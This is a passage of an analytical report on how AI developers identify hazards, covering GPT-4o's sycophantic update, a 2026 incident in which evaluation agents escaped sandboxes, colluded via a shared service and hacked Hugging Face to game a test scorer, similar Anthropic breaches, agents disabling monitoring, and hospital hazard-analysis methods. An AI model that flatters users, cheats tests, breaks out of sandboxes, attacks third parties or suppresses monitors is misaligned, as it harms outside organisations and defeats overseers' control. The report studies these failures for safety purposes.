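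Monitoring after release is also a poor substitute for a threshold when the hazard is the model's ability itself. Staff can close an account that runs thousands of fake personas, but they would find it harder to notice a model that slightly changes the political views of millions of ordinary users, because no account would look suspicious.

Such claims would be easier to check if developers reported tests of their ordinary policies alongside catastrophic risks, as Meta did in its report on Muse Spark. Those tests covered violence, child safety, criminal wrongdoing and ideological balance, so readers can see how Meta treated some of the hazards that its catastrophic-risk framework leaves out, and can compare the results when the next model appears.

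### What would settle the dispute

The simplest step would be for OpenAI to state which of the five criteria persuasion fails and what evidence would change that judgment. Better experiments could settle the matter if the problem is measurement, but probably not if it is severity. In that case, critics would do better to work on scenarios such as the vaccine campaign.

An independent panel could also apply the five criteria to persuasion, self-improvement, nuclear weapons and dependence on bad advice, using the same standard of evidence for each. If self-improvement passed and persuasion failed, OpenAI's decision to treat them differently would look much more justified. If both passed or both failed, the company would have to explain that decision.

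To test the capability itself, researchers could build on the Carnegie Endowment's idea. They might have professional campaigners and a model each try to persuade similar groups of people to do something that takes effort, then check a month later who had done it. The key measure would be the cost per person who acted. If the model made this much cheaper across several subjects and countries, it would be hard to argue that persuasion was unmeasurable or offered nothing new. OpenAI's decision would be easier to defend if the effects disappeared within days.

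Outside testers could check the developer's monitoring by running small, harmless influence campaigns under agreed rules. They might promote an invented brand of tea through 200 fake accounts and count how many the developer found. A high detection rate would support the claim that ordinary monitoring can handle this hazard, but the test wouldn't cover persuasion in ordinary conversations without an organised campaign.

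Some of the disagreement is about values. No experiment can show whether a manipulated election belongs in the same category as thousands of deaths. OpenAI chose in 2025 to count only deaths, injuries and financial losses, but European regulators require developers to assess manipulation.

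## Do hazards fall between separate assessments?

Leaving a hazard to another team works only if that team knows it is responsible for the hazard and can delay a release or stop a test because of it. Several incidents in 2025 and 2026 help show whether this happens in practice. Most of the evidence comes from the developers, who know the most about what went wrong but have reasons to present it favourably.

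### GPT-4o's sycophancy

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI recognised the problem by April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early view was that the changes together had weakened the training signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

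OpenAI had several kinds of review that might have caught this.

| Review | What it mainly checked | Why it didn't stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | Direct harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide | The hazard didn't need a malicious user |
| Frontier-risk tests, for the most capable models | Severe harm, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons | Flattery was a different kind of harm |
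| Tests of ability and behaviour | Maths, coding, chat and personality | Scores generally looked good, and no release test tracked sycophancy |
| Expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some thought it was slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings and preferences | The users liked it |

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but their work had not yet become part of the release process. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a release.

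This is a fairly clear case of a company identifying a hazard that none of its assessments tested for. Bad judgement also played a part, since OpenAI knew about the testers' doubts and released the update anyway. But the testers had only an impression to set against good scores and happy users. A sycophancy test would have given them a score to cite. The user trial was also a particularly poor check on this hazard, because people tend to like flattery.

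Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even if it could measure them only roughly, and it began adding sycophancy tests to the release process. It acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Flattery is more dangerous when someone is deciding whether to stop taking medication than when they want help with a poem, so the hazard had grown partly because people were using ChatGPT differently.

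### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, which measures how well they can find and exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet and away from each other. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the models' full abilities. An internal research model that it never intended to release was responsible for most of what followed, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

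OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Some of those 198 may have been impossible, but agents rarely gave up on them. The agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet through a shared internal service that supplied software packages. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to pass the test. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

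METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on their attempts to look up solutions. On either account, no human told them to attack anyone, and they gained nothing by it. They believed the scorer would check how they got an answer, but OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't.

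The attack took place between July 11 and 13, but OpenAI's technical report shows that staff had seen parts of the problem weeks earlier.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July 5 incident |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the shared service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
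| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access to the service | They took the service offline, rebuilt it and closed the known holes; cyber tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 17 | OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had reported a breach | It contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| July 19 | Another security alert | Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs, and linked them to the breach the next day |

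By July 5, different people at OpenAI had seen the message board, the internet access and the damage to the service. The leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. They treated the outage as an intrusion and cleaned it up quite thoroughly. They did not address why agents kept trying to get out, so the agents found another way out within days.

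### Who could have owned the hazard?

At least three groups could have treated this hazard as their responsibility. The cyber evaluation team wanted to know what a model could do, and switched off safeguards to find out. Security staff had to keep the sandbox closed. Alignment researchers knew that models cheat on tests and had built monitors that read agents' reasoning and flag misbehaviour.

Each group's choices made sense if the others' protections worked. Switching off safeguards is reasonable in a closed sandbox, and a sandbox with a few weak points is less worrying if somebody is watching the agents. But the monitors that read the agents' reasoning did not run on these evaluations, which had the fewest safeguards. Those monitors covered many of the frontier training runs and most internal use of coding agents.

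OpenAI concludes in its technical report that agents' behaviour does not always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories" and that recognising it can require several specialist teams. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, describes separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents. An agent that breaks into a software service to cheat on a test could come under either plan.

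The same framework mentions sandboxes in its security chapter, in a table row about insider threats, alongside staff screening and training. A reader looking for what would stop a model from leaving its test environment would have had to look in that row. We can't tell from one table row how OpenAI's engineers thought about sandboxes.

### Did the frameworks cover internal tests?

The Frontier Governance Framework covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that result from circumventing oversight mechanisms. The model behind most of the attack was never going to be released, and even "deployed internally" describes it poorly, because it was being evaluated rather than doing practical work for staff. The framework does not say which internal cases count, though breaking out of a sandbox could be seen as circumventing oversight.

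The framework listed loss of control as a risk. OpenAI's definition includes evading a developer's controls and conduct that would be theft if a human did it, which fits the attack well. The tiers meant to measure how serious the risk has become fit less well. To reach Tier 2, a model must be able to evade detection reliably, including by monitors that read its reasoning, but the agents discussed their plans quite openly in their reasoning. A model could therefore attack another company in this way and still not qualify for Tier 2. OpenAI did call most of these tiers exploratory.

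OpenAI's other framework, the Preparedness Framework as revised in 2025, had a similar gap. It requires safeguards before deployment when a model reaches the High threshold, but requires them during development only when a model reaches Critical. OpenAI did not assign Critical to any model for cybersecurity until Astra, in September 2026. A High model that stayed inside the company could therefore be tested without triggering either requirement. A severity floor could also have excluded the attack from a catastrophic-risk assessment, since nobody died and nothing suggests damage in the billions of dollars.

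It is harder to show that narrow scope caused the incident. OpenAI wrote the governance framework mainly for legal purposes and was already monitoring many training runs and internal coding agents that the framework may not have covered. If staff had monitored only what the framework required, they would probably have monitored less.

So a wider scope might have changed nothing by itself. It would probably have helped by requiring someone to assess the ExploitGym runs before they started and write down which protections the runs relied on. That person would have had a good chance of noticing that the monitors were off. Without such a requirement, staff in several teams had to decide for themselves what was sensible in internal testing.

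### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic disclosed on July 30, 2026, that three of its models (Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model) had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

"Misconfigured" suggests that Anthropic knew its evaluations could reach real systems and meant to prevent it, which would make this mainly a failed safeguard. Anthropic's compliance framework also listed cyber offence and loss of control already. But the first of these evaluations took place about three months before the disclosure, and anyone responsible for checking where the agents' traffic went should have noticed sooner. Anthropic may have made someone responsible for the hazard without making anyone responsible for checking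 the safeguard.

The Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* reports that agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into hundreds of company and government systems in Australia and the US during 2026. This makes it unlikely that the cause was one careless team at one company. The Gazette describes only the outcome, so we can't tell whether the Meta and Google breaches had the same cause as the others.

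Using outside contractors can create another gap between assessments. Developers hire companies such as Irregular, the security laboratory that tested Astra, to run some of their cyber evaluations. A developer could assume that the contractor had isolated the test, while the contractor assumed that the model would stay within its instructions. Both companies' hazard registers might then omit an attack on a third party. To avoid this, the contract could name who confirms before each run that the test cannot reach outside systems, and who monitors the run.

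### Was the hazard known, and did the safeguards simply fail?

A rival explanation for the Hugging Face attack is that OpenAI knew about the danger, had people responsible for it, and failed to control it. OpenAI designed its sandbox partly to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic, but the agents got through by using previously unknown flaws, including in the software that OpenAI's shared service ran on. OpenAI also knew about cheating on tests, having published an example about ten years earlier. If this explanation is right, better hazard identification would have helped little, and OpenAI needed stronger barriers and faster responses.

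Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents the technical report roughly as an account of signs that the company missed or failed to act on. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further and sued OpenAI in November 2026, accusing it of making agents without adequate safeguards and monitoring (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). Bonta calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

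The rival explanation fits the sandbox well. Somebody was responsible for it and understood its purpose, but the agents were better at finding flaws than its designers had expected. The explanation fits the missing monitors less well, because OpenAI had the monitoring tool and was using it elsewhere. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to get better at detecting these behaviours. But a weaker monitor might still have detected hundreds of agents discussing an attack.

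It also doesn't explain the response on July 5 very well. If OpenAI had fully understood the hazard and given it an owner, the owner should have recognised a message board between supposedly isolated agents as a serious failure. Instead, the leaders of the response didn't know the message board existed. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI later concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. That makes it more plausible that the mistake was treating it as a security problem.

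Bonta points to culture instead. If culture was the cause, staff may have understood the danger and carried on because they wanted results. The June 27 advice to let the run continue is consistent with this, but also with an on-call engineer seeing agents misuse a software service and reasonably thinking that whoever ran the service should deal with it. The published record isn't enough to distinguish between the two.

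On the evidence so far, OpenAI had listed the general hazard and had not openly screened it out. Someone was responsible for the sandbox, but that safeguard failed. Nobody seems to have been responsible for the wider job of watching for agents working together to escape a test, and this probably turned a contained failure into an attack on another company. OpenAI has not published its internal risk registers, so this is a judgement about what probably happened.

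### What the developers changed

OpenAI's first changes addressed who is responsible. It is adding a misalignment protocol to its existing plan for AI safety incidents. The protocol will set out which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must join the response, and who can pause a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof from June, when a run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop.

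OpenAI also made monitoring mandatory when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluations. For Astra-class models, the rule covers all tool use. Because the requirement depends on the model's abilities and access, a team can no longer skip monitoring by calling its work an evaluation.

The new arrangements had an early test on September 20, when a model in training got past OpenAI's network isolation and gained limited internet access, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The barrier had failed again, but OpenAI responded far more strongly than in June. It is hard to know how much the new rules contributed, since everyone at OpenAI was presumably paying close attention by then.

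A week later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an aspiration and was still writing a framework for it.

In November, OpenAI said a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and says it should not rely on sandboxes alone. It also has teams of its own models continually try to reach the internet or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. These behaviours are similar to the two things that went wrong before the July attack, so OpenAI now tests for this hazard.

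The stages largely fix the gap in scope, because the process now includes research as a stage of its own. But a review that takes place only when a model advances would miss a model like the one behind the attack, which was never going to leave the research stage. For such models, the important commitment is OpenAI's statement that it evaluates models and safeguards at every stage.

OpenAI announced the stages in a blog post, which is easier to change than a framework. It has promised to publish a changelog within 30 days of any material update to its governance framework. OpenAI could make the new practice firmer by rewriting the framework's sentence on scope to plainly cover research models during training and testing.

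More monitoring also makes teams more dependent on the monitors. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says the lawsuit cites an early October report by OpenAI that agents used inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If several teams now rely on the same monitors, they need to know who checks that the monitors still work.

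ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will also give four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to its internal models and systems. Transluce's work is closest to hazard identification, because it will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so this time outsiders will examine a run before anyone knows whether it has gone wrong.

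Anthropic's response was narrower, at least at first. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A pause gives staff time to find configuration mistakes, but somebody has to keep checking the configuration after work resumes.

### Would another method have caught these cases?

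A broad screen would have added little to what OpenAI already knew about sycophancy. The Model Spec mentioned the hazard, and staff were discussing it. A screen would have helped only if it had required a decision on each hazard listed, such as "the behaviour team will test for this and can block a release". Reviewers might also have set sycophancy aside as too mild, especially if they didn't realise how many people were asking ChatGPT for personal advice.

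A system analysis such as STPA would have had a better chance of finding the hazard. Analysts would have examined the decision whether to approve a release, and much of the feedback behind that decision came from users saying what they liked. They would have asked how that feedback could look good while the model was causing harm, and flattery is one of the first answers many people would think of. They would also have had reason to ask who could block a release over a behaviour problem, and would have found the answer unclear.

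For the Hugging Face attack, the timing of a screen matters more than its breadth. A broad screen based on the EU's Code of Practice could have prompted someone to consider agents working together, because the Code lists collusion between AI systems as a source of risk. But the Code's full assessment is due before release, and the model involved had no release date, so a screen would have had to begin during training to cover it.

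A system analysis could have found several of the weaknesses if the analysts had included the test environment. Their diagram would have shown many supposedly separate agents using one shared service for installing software, which had some access to the internet. They could have assumed that an agent might misuse anything it could reach, without predicting the particular flaw. They might also have noticed that a researcher who saw strange behaviour had no clear way to contact the people who could stop a run. However, it is unclear whether anyone would have spent weeks analysing a service for installing software.

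Neither method seems necessary for Anthropic's case. An automatic check that a test environment cannot reach real systems, repeated during each run, would have addressed the problem more directly. STPA might lead analysts to recommend such a check, but an ordinary security review might too.

All of these judgements are made with hindsight, and it is easy to draw the right line on a diagram once an attacker has used it. The attack surprised people who knew the field well. One of the investigators called it "an absolutely wild incident" on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and Hugging Face's chief executive said it felt unprecedented. An analyst in April 2026 could reasonably have predicted that an agent might try to leave its sandbox, but would have needed a good deal of imagination to predict hundreds of agents dividing up the work.

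Hindsight is a weaker excuse for what happened later, because by the end of June OpenAI's responders had seen agents using the message board. A fair judgement still depends on how many other alerts they were handling. Letting a strange run continue looks careless if security staff saw only two that month. The decision is easier to understand if they saw 200 and nearly all were harmless, though that many false alarms would also mean the alerts weren't working well.

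### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be internal records from before each incident. These would include risk registers, approvals for the tests, and the messages in which staff decided whether to escalate what they had seen. An investigator could sort the cases like this:

| What the earlier records show | Explanation | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| No team mentions the hazard | Unlisted | More ways of finding hazards |
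| A team lists it and sets it aside | Screened out | Better criteria, and a date to review the decision |
| Teams mention it, but none accepts responsibility | Unowned | A named owner who can stop the work |
| A named owner relies on a safeguard that breaks | Failed safeguard | Stronger or additional safeguards |
| An owner sees the danger and chooses to continue | Accepted risk, or bad judgement | Different incentives, or an outside check |

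METR's investigation can't show whether hazards fell between separate assessments at OpenAI, because it covered the agents' behaviour in July and excluded the earlier incidents in training and the company's planned remedies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for companies to track such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models and analyse training data. To find out who was responsible for handling a hazard, they would also need to interview staff and read the records in the table. California's lawsuit might make some of those records public.

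One incident, however well documented, could be unusual. METR has collected 44 cases of agents that acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, while Bonta refers to 80 known incidents involving OpenAI. The two evidently count different things. Investigators could agree on a definition and have two people classify each case independently. If most cases were failed safeguards with clear owners, the argument that hazards fall between assessments would look much weaker. If many had no clear owner, developers would have good reason to compare what their teams exclude before starting the next test.

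An experiment that collected predictions in advance would avoid hindsight. Before a new series of internal tests, a developer could give the same plans to three groups: its usual specialist teams, a group doing a broad screen and a group using STPA. Each group would have the same number of hours to write down what could go wrong, who should be responsible for it and which warning signs to expect. An outsider would keep the answers sealed until the tests were over, then compare them with the incidents and near misses that occurred.

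## Does breadth cost depth, and can missed hazards be counted?

Equal hours matter in such an experiment because the main objection to a broad screen is that it takes time from specialists. People who favour separate assessments argue that a group covering everything from ransomware to users' habits will write entries too shallow to turn into tests, such as "the agent could damage infrastructure". People who favour breadth reply that a first pass takes little time and that only the hazards it selects need months of expert work.

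A developer choosing between these views would want to know how much effort a first pass takes, how much it misses and whether it selects the right hazards. AI developers have published little evidence on these questions, but hospitals have tried hazard analysis on their own work and counted the results.

### The cost of a first pass

A typical hospital FMEA, which examines how each part of a process could fail, takes about 96 hours of staff time, with eight people attending eight 90-minute meetings. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) quotes this figure from Franklin, Shebl and Barber, who averaged published studies. The 96 hours include scoring the failures and recommending changes, so listing the hazards takes only part of that time.

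Suppose the developer of the coding agent divided its work into 20 processes, such as training, internal testing and customer support, and spent 96 hours on each. The total would be 1,920 hours, or about a year's work for one person, which is modest for a large AI company.

But the right people may not have time. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents. Staff proposed 19 topics and completed eight analyses. Seven others weren't done because the participants had no time, three because the person in charge thought the analysis unnecessary, and one because the unit couldn't find a suitable process.

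This partly supports the advocates of separate assessments. A developer can hire more staff, but it may have only two or three people who can tell whether a browser exploit is serious. If each of them spends 12 hours on a broad screen in the month before a release, each has 12 fewer hours for testing. A shorter method would ease the problem if it still found most of the hazards.

### A quick method against a slow one

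*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared SWIFT, a quick method that uses "what if" questions, with a slower method, a healthcare version of FMEA. Both were used at a London service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots.

Each method had its own team of three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. None of them had used such methods before. The same facilitators ran both workshops on the same day, and both teams worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks. Two researchers then compared the lists.

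| | SWIFT | Healthcare FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of workshop | 2 hours | 6 hours, including lunch |
| Risks found | 61 | 72 |
| Also on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly on the other list | 11 | 14 |
| Not on the other list | 33 | 42 |

The numbers of matches differ slightly because one entry on a list could correspond to two on the other.

SWIFT found about six risks per hour of staff time, compared with fewer than three for FMEA, excluding lunch and the facilitators' time. This slightly overstates SWIFT's advantage, because the FMEA team also rated every risk and decided which ones to study further.

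However, the quick pass missed a lot, including hazards that deserved more work. The FMEA team gave the highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to pursue. None of the 12 had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all. One of the seven was the risk that staff would record the wrong dose.

The SWIFT results also show signs of the shallowness that critics of breadth complain about. The SWIFT team chose "failure or delay in referral" as one of its three most important risks. This covers roughly the same risks as several separate FMEA entries, which would be more useful to someone designing a safeguard. The SWIFT team also found 16 risks in the first of the seven tasks but only five in the last, while the FMEA team found eight and 12. The SWIFT team may have been running out of time, and four of its five members named lack of time as a limitation. But all five FMEA participants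 said the same, even though their workshop was three times as long.

Potts and colleagues conclude that SWIFT appeared less effective for clinical processes, though still useful alongside another method. They base this partly on the SWIFT participants reporting no new hazards, but their table shows all five reporting that SWIFT did identify new hazards, so either the text or the table must be wrong. The high-priority risks missing from the SWIFT results are better evidence for their conclusion.

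Both teams missed some of the most serious problems. Earlier incident investigations had identified communication with other services, particularly family doctors, as a key weakness. The workshops barely touched on it because the diagram covered only tasks under the clinic's direct control. Nobody in either workshop mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the clinic takes blood. The FMEA group did discuss how well patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it didn't fit the procedure.

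Spending more hours within the same scope might not have helped with any of this. Potts and colleagues suggest that teams record issues that seem out of scope and review them regularly, in case the scope needs to change. An AI developer could do this with almost no effort. For example, if its screen covers only released models, someone could still record a concern about an internal test.

### Two teams with the same method

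The two workshops differed in both method and people, so the trial can't show which explains the gap between the lists. In an earlier trial, from 2009, Shebl, Franklin and Barber had two hospital teams apply the same method, FMEA, to the same process, the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin.

According to Westgard, the two teams each found about 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. The teams didn't agree on the five most important failures. One team made 26 recommendations and the other made 39, with nine in common.

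So each team found roughly a third of what the other found, even though both used the same method. Potts and colleagues got a similar figure when they compared different methods and counted each partial match as half a match. This suggests that who does the analysis may matter about as much as which method they use. The evidence is thin, since the trials studied different processes and may have judged matches differently. But a developer that spent months choosing between SWIFT and FMEA, then gave the job to one team, might have focused too much on the method and too little on who would apply it.

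In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) later checked the two teams' work against incidents that hospital staff had reported between January 2006 and January 2009. Nine of the 22 relevant incidents were of types that neither team had listed. In seven of these, a patient missed a dose, and in the other two, a doctor prescribed the wrong route for the drug. Missed doses were the most commonly reported failure. The teams began work in 2009, so they could probably have found this problem in their own hospitals' files.

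Incident reports are a poor standard for judging a list, because staff report only a small share of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which reporting systems caught about 6% of the harmful events that a review of patients' records found. The hospitals may therefore have had other kinds of failure that neither the teams nor the database recorded. Still, the two teams' failure to list missed doses is hard to excuse, because both were made up of professionals examining how patients get a drug.

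### Does the first pass select the right hazards?

The case for a quick first pass depends on whether it can pick out the most important hazards as well as find them. One hospital study gives it some support. Staff found 102 risks in SWIFT sessions, and the top 20 recommendations covered about 75% of the total estimated risk, according to *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety*, a review of methods used around surgery. If AI hazards followed a similar pattern, specialists could concentrate on a fairly small number of them.

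However, the 75% is a share of the risk people estimated for the hazards they had listed. A hazard that nobody listed adds nothing to the total, however dangerous it is. The figure also depends on the scores, and different people can score the same hazard very differently. In the antibiotics trial, one team's total risk score was nearly four times the other's.

Part of the trouble is arithmetic. In FMEA, people usually rate a failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for probability and for how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three ratings to get a priority score:

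3 × 8 × 8 = 192

8 × 3 × 8 = 192

The two failures get equal priority, although the second is much more severe. If a team raises the severity of each by one point, the first score rises by 64 and the second by only 24. Multiplying the ratings also makes a rough opinion look precise. Shebl and colleagues point out that the ratings are only rankings, so there is no good reason to think a severity of 8 is twice as bad as a 4.

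Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, showed that different scoring procedures can rank the same failures differently. They suggest that teams agree on scores through discussion, since averaging would hide disagreements. This seems especially important for AI, where one person may score a hazard high because they know something the others don't. For example, if a security specialist rates the chance of an agent leaving its sandbox at 9 and everyone else rates it at 2, the team would learn more from the specialist's reason than from the average.

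AI developers also have to avoid choosing hazards because they are the easiest to test. Touzet and colleagues found that work on quantifying AI risk depends more on which measurements are available than on which scenarios matter most. Where that happens, specialists may study the same few hazards in more depth each year, regardless of what the initial screening finds.

### How far these results apply to AI

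Neither trial compared the two designs in dispute, specialists working apart and a mixed group working together. Every hospital team included people from different jobs, so the trials show how much one mixed group can miss. They were also small, with 10 people in one and 14 in the other.

Warfarin treatment was much easier to describe than a frontier model. A clinic invites a patient, takes a blood sample and sets a dose, and the hospital teams had a finished diagram of these steps. A team studying a coding agent would have to decide what the steps were, and customers might use the agent in ways that no diagram included. The findings of two AI teams starting without a diagram might therefore overlap even less than the hospital teams' findings did.

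People who work on AI safety, however, read many of the same papers and incident reports. Two teams at different companies would probably both list biological weapons within ten minutes. Their lists might overlap more than the hospital teams' lists because of this shared reading, so the greater overlap wouldn't mean that their lists were closer to complete.

The comparison also depends on how detailed the entries are. The hospital teams wrote entries such as "failure to document". If two AI teams both write "cyber offence", their lists match even if one team means ransomware and the other means an agent attacking a server during a test. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Many developers may therefore not have entries detailed enough to compare.

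A single workshop can't be relied on to find every hazard, even in a familiar process, and this is the finding that transfers best to AI. Practitioners don't seem to act on it, despite long experience. In *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 49 of 62 studies used only one method and 12 used two.

### Estimating what both teams missed

If two teams study the same system, the overlap between their lists of hazards can give a rough estimate of how many hazards neither found. The technique, capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. A zoologist catches some fish, marks them, puts them back and later catches some more. If half of the fish in the second catch are marked, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish in the lake.

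For hazards, suppose that one team finds *n*₁ and another finds *n*₂, with *m* on both lists. The second team has found a share *m*/*n*₁ of the first team's hazards. If it has found the same share of all the hazards that exist, *N*, then *n*₂/*N* = *m*/*n*₁, so:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose two teams study the coding agent and find 40 and 30 hazards, with 20 in common. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50, so about ten remain unfound.

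Now suppose both teams had started from the same taxonomy and again found 40 and 30 hazards, but with 25 in common. The estimate falls to 48. The teams have found 45, so only three appear to remain. This result looks more reassuring, even though the agent is the same and the teams have found five fewer hazards than before.

The reassurance may be false because the formula works only if the teams are independent and every hazard is about equally easy to find. A shared taxonomy can break both conditions. Here is one way the teams could get these numbers when the true total is still 60:

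| | On the taxonomy | Not on the taxonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards that exist | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Found by the first team | 29 | 11 | 40 |
| Found by the second team | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Found by both | 23 | 2 | 25 |
| Found by neither | 0 | 15 | 15 |

Fifteen hazards remain, not three, and none is in the taxonomy. The teams agree mostly because they used the same prompts. Two teams that asked the same language model for ideas would have a similar problem.

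The developer could partly correct for this by applying the formula separately to hazards on and off the taxonomy. In this example, the two estimates are about 30 and 33, close to the true numbers, and add up to 63. But the second estimate is based on only two shared hazards. It would have been 66 if the teams had shared one, and 22 if they had shared three. A developer could reasonably conclude that many unlisted hazards remain, but could not tell how many.

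Potts and colleagues applied a slightly adjusted version of the formula to the warfarin clinic and estimated a total of 190 risks. The two workshops had found roughly 110 different risks between them, which implies that both missed about 80. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a match. Under the simple formula, counting every partial match as a full one gives about 150 risks, while ignoring partial matches gives more than 260.

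The estimate of 190 is probably too low. The teams shared a diagram and facilitators, which would tend to make their lists more alike. The estimate also can't include hazards that neither team had any real chance of finding, such as those outside the diagram. Similarly, zoologists using nets with holes too big to catch small fish would leave those fish out of their estimate, however many times they cast the nets.

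The antibiotics trial probably had this problem too. The formula gives about 147 possible failures, of which the teams had found 83. This estimate indicates roughly how many failures they missed, but the teams needed the incident database to identify missed doses and to learn that these were the most commonly reported failure.

Separate assessments would cause the opposite error, an overestimate. If a misuse team finds 40 hazards and a reliability team finds 30, they may share only two because they were looking for different things. The formula would then give an uninformative estimate of 600 hazards. To use the method, the developer would need two misuse teams, or two broad groups, working independently. This doubles the cost of the first pass, though two short workshops with different people may still cost less than one long one.

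In capture-recapture, a small overlap between the hazards found by two teams that had the same job is therefore good evidence that hazards remain, but a large overlap is much weaker evidence that few do, particularly if the teams shared a taxonomy, a training course or a favourite set of papers. Like the 3/*n* bound on failures after clean tests, the result is only as reliable as its assumption of independence.

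### What outside ratings measure

Developers mostly keep their hazard lists private, so outsiders can't compare the lists and instead rate published documents. In the most recent large rating exercise, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to June 3, 2026.

Risk identification is one of four indicators behind each company's grade for safety frameworks, and the index doesn't grade it separately. Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D− without having published a framework. The Future of Life Institute explains that their ratings largely reflect China's regulations, so these two grades don't measure how many hazards the companies found.

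The index also grades companies on risk assessment, based on what they have done rather than what they have promised. Reviewers consider, for example, whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities and lets outsiders check the results. OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+, partly because it ran a broad range of tests. Less than six weeks after the cutoff for evidence, its agents attacked Hugging Face. The grade may still have been fair, since other companies could have been worse. But reviewers could not have learned from public documents and survey answers that the monitors were off during certain internal tests. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

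The evidence for the previous edition, from 2025, separated known risks from unknown ones. All five companies that had frameworks named specific domains of known risk, but they had much less to offer on finding new ones:

- Meta had the clearest process. It held workshops with experts to look for new catastrophic outcomes, and designed new assessments if it found any.
- Google DeepMind promised to keep assessing whether severe risks might arise in other domains.
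- Anthropic's policy had no specific step for finding new kinds of risk before release, though the company ran red-teaming and bug bounties that could reveal some.
- OpenAI also relied on red-teaming, other adversarial testing and bug bounties.
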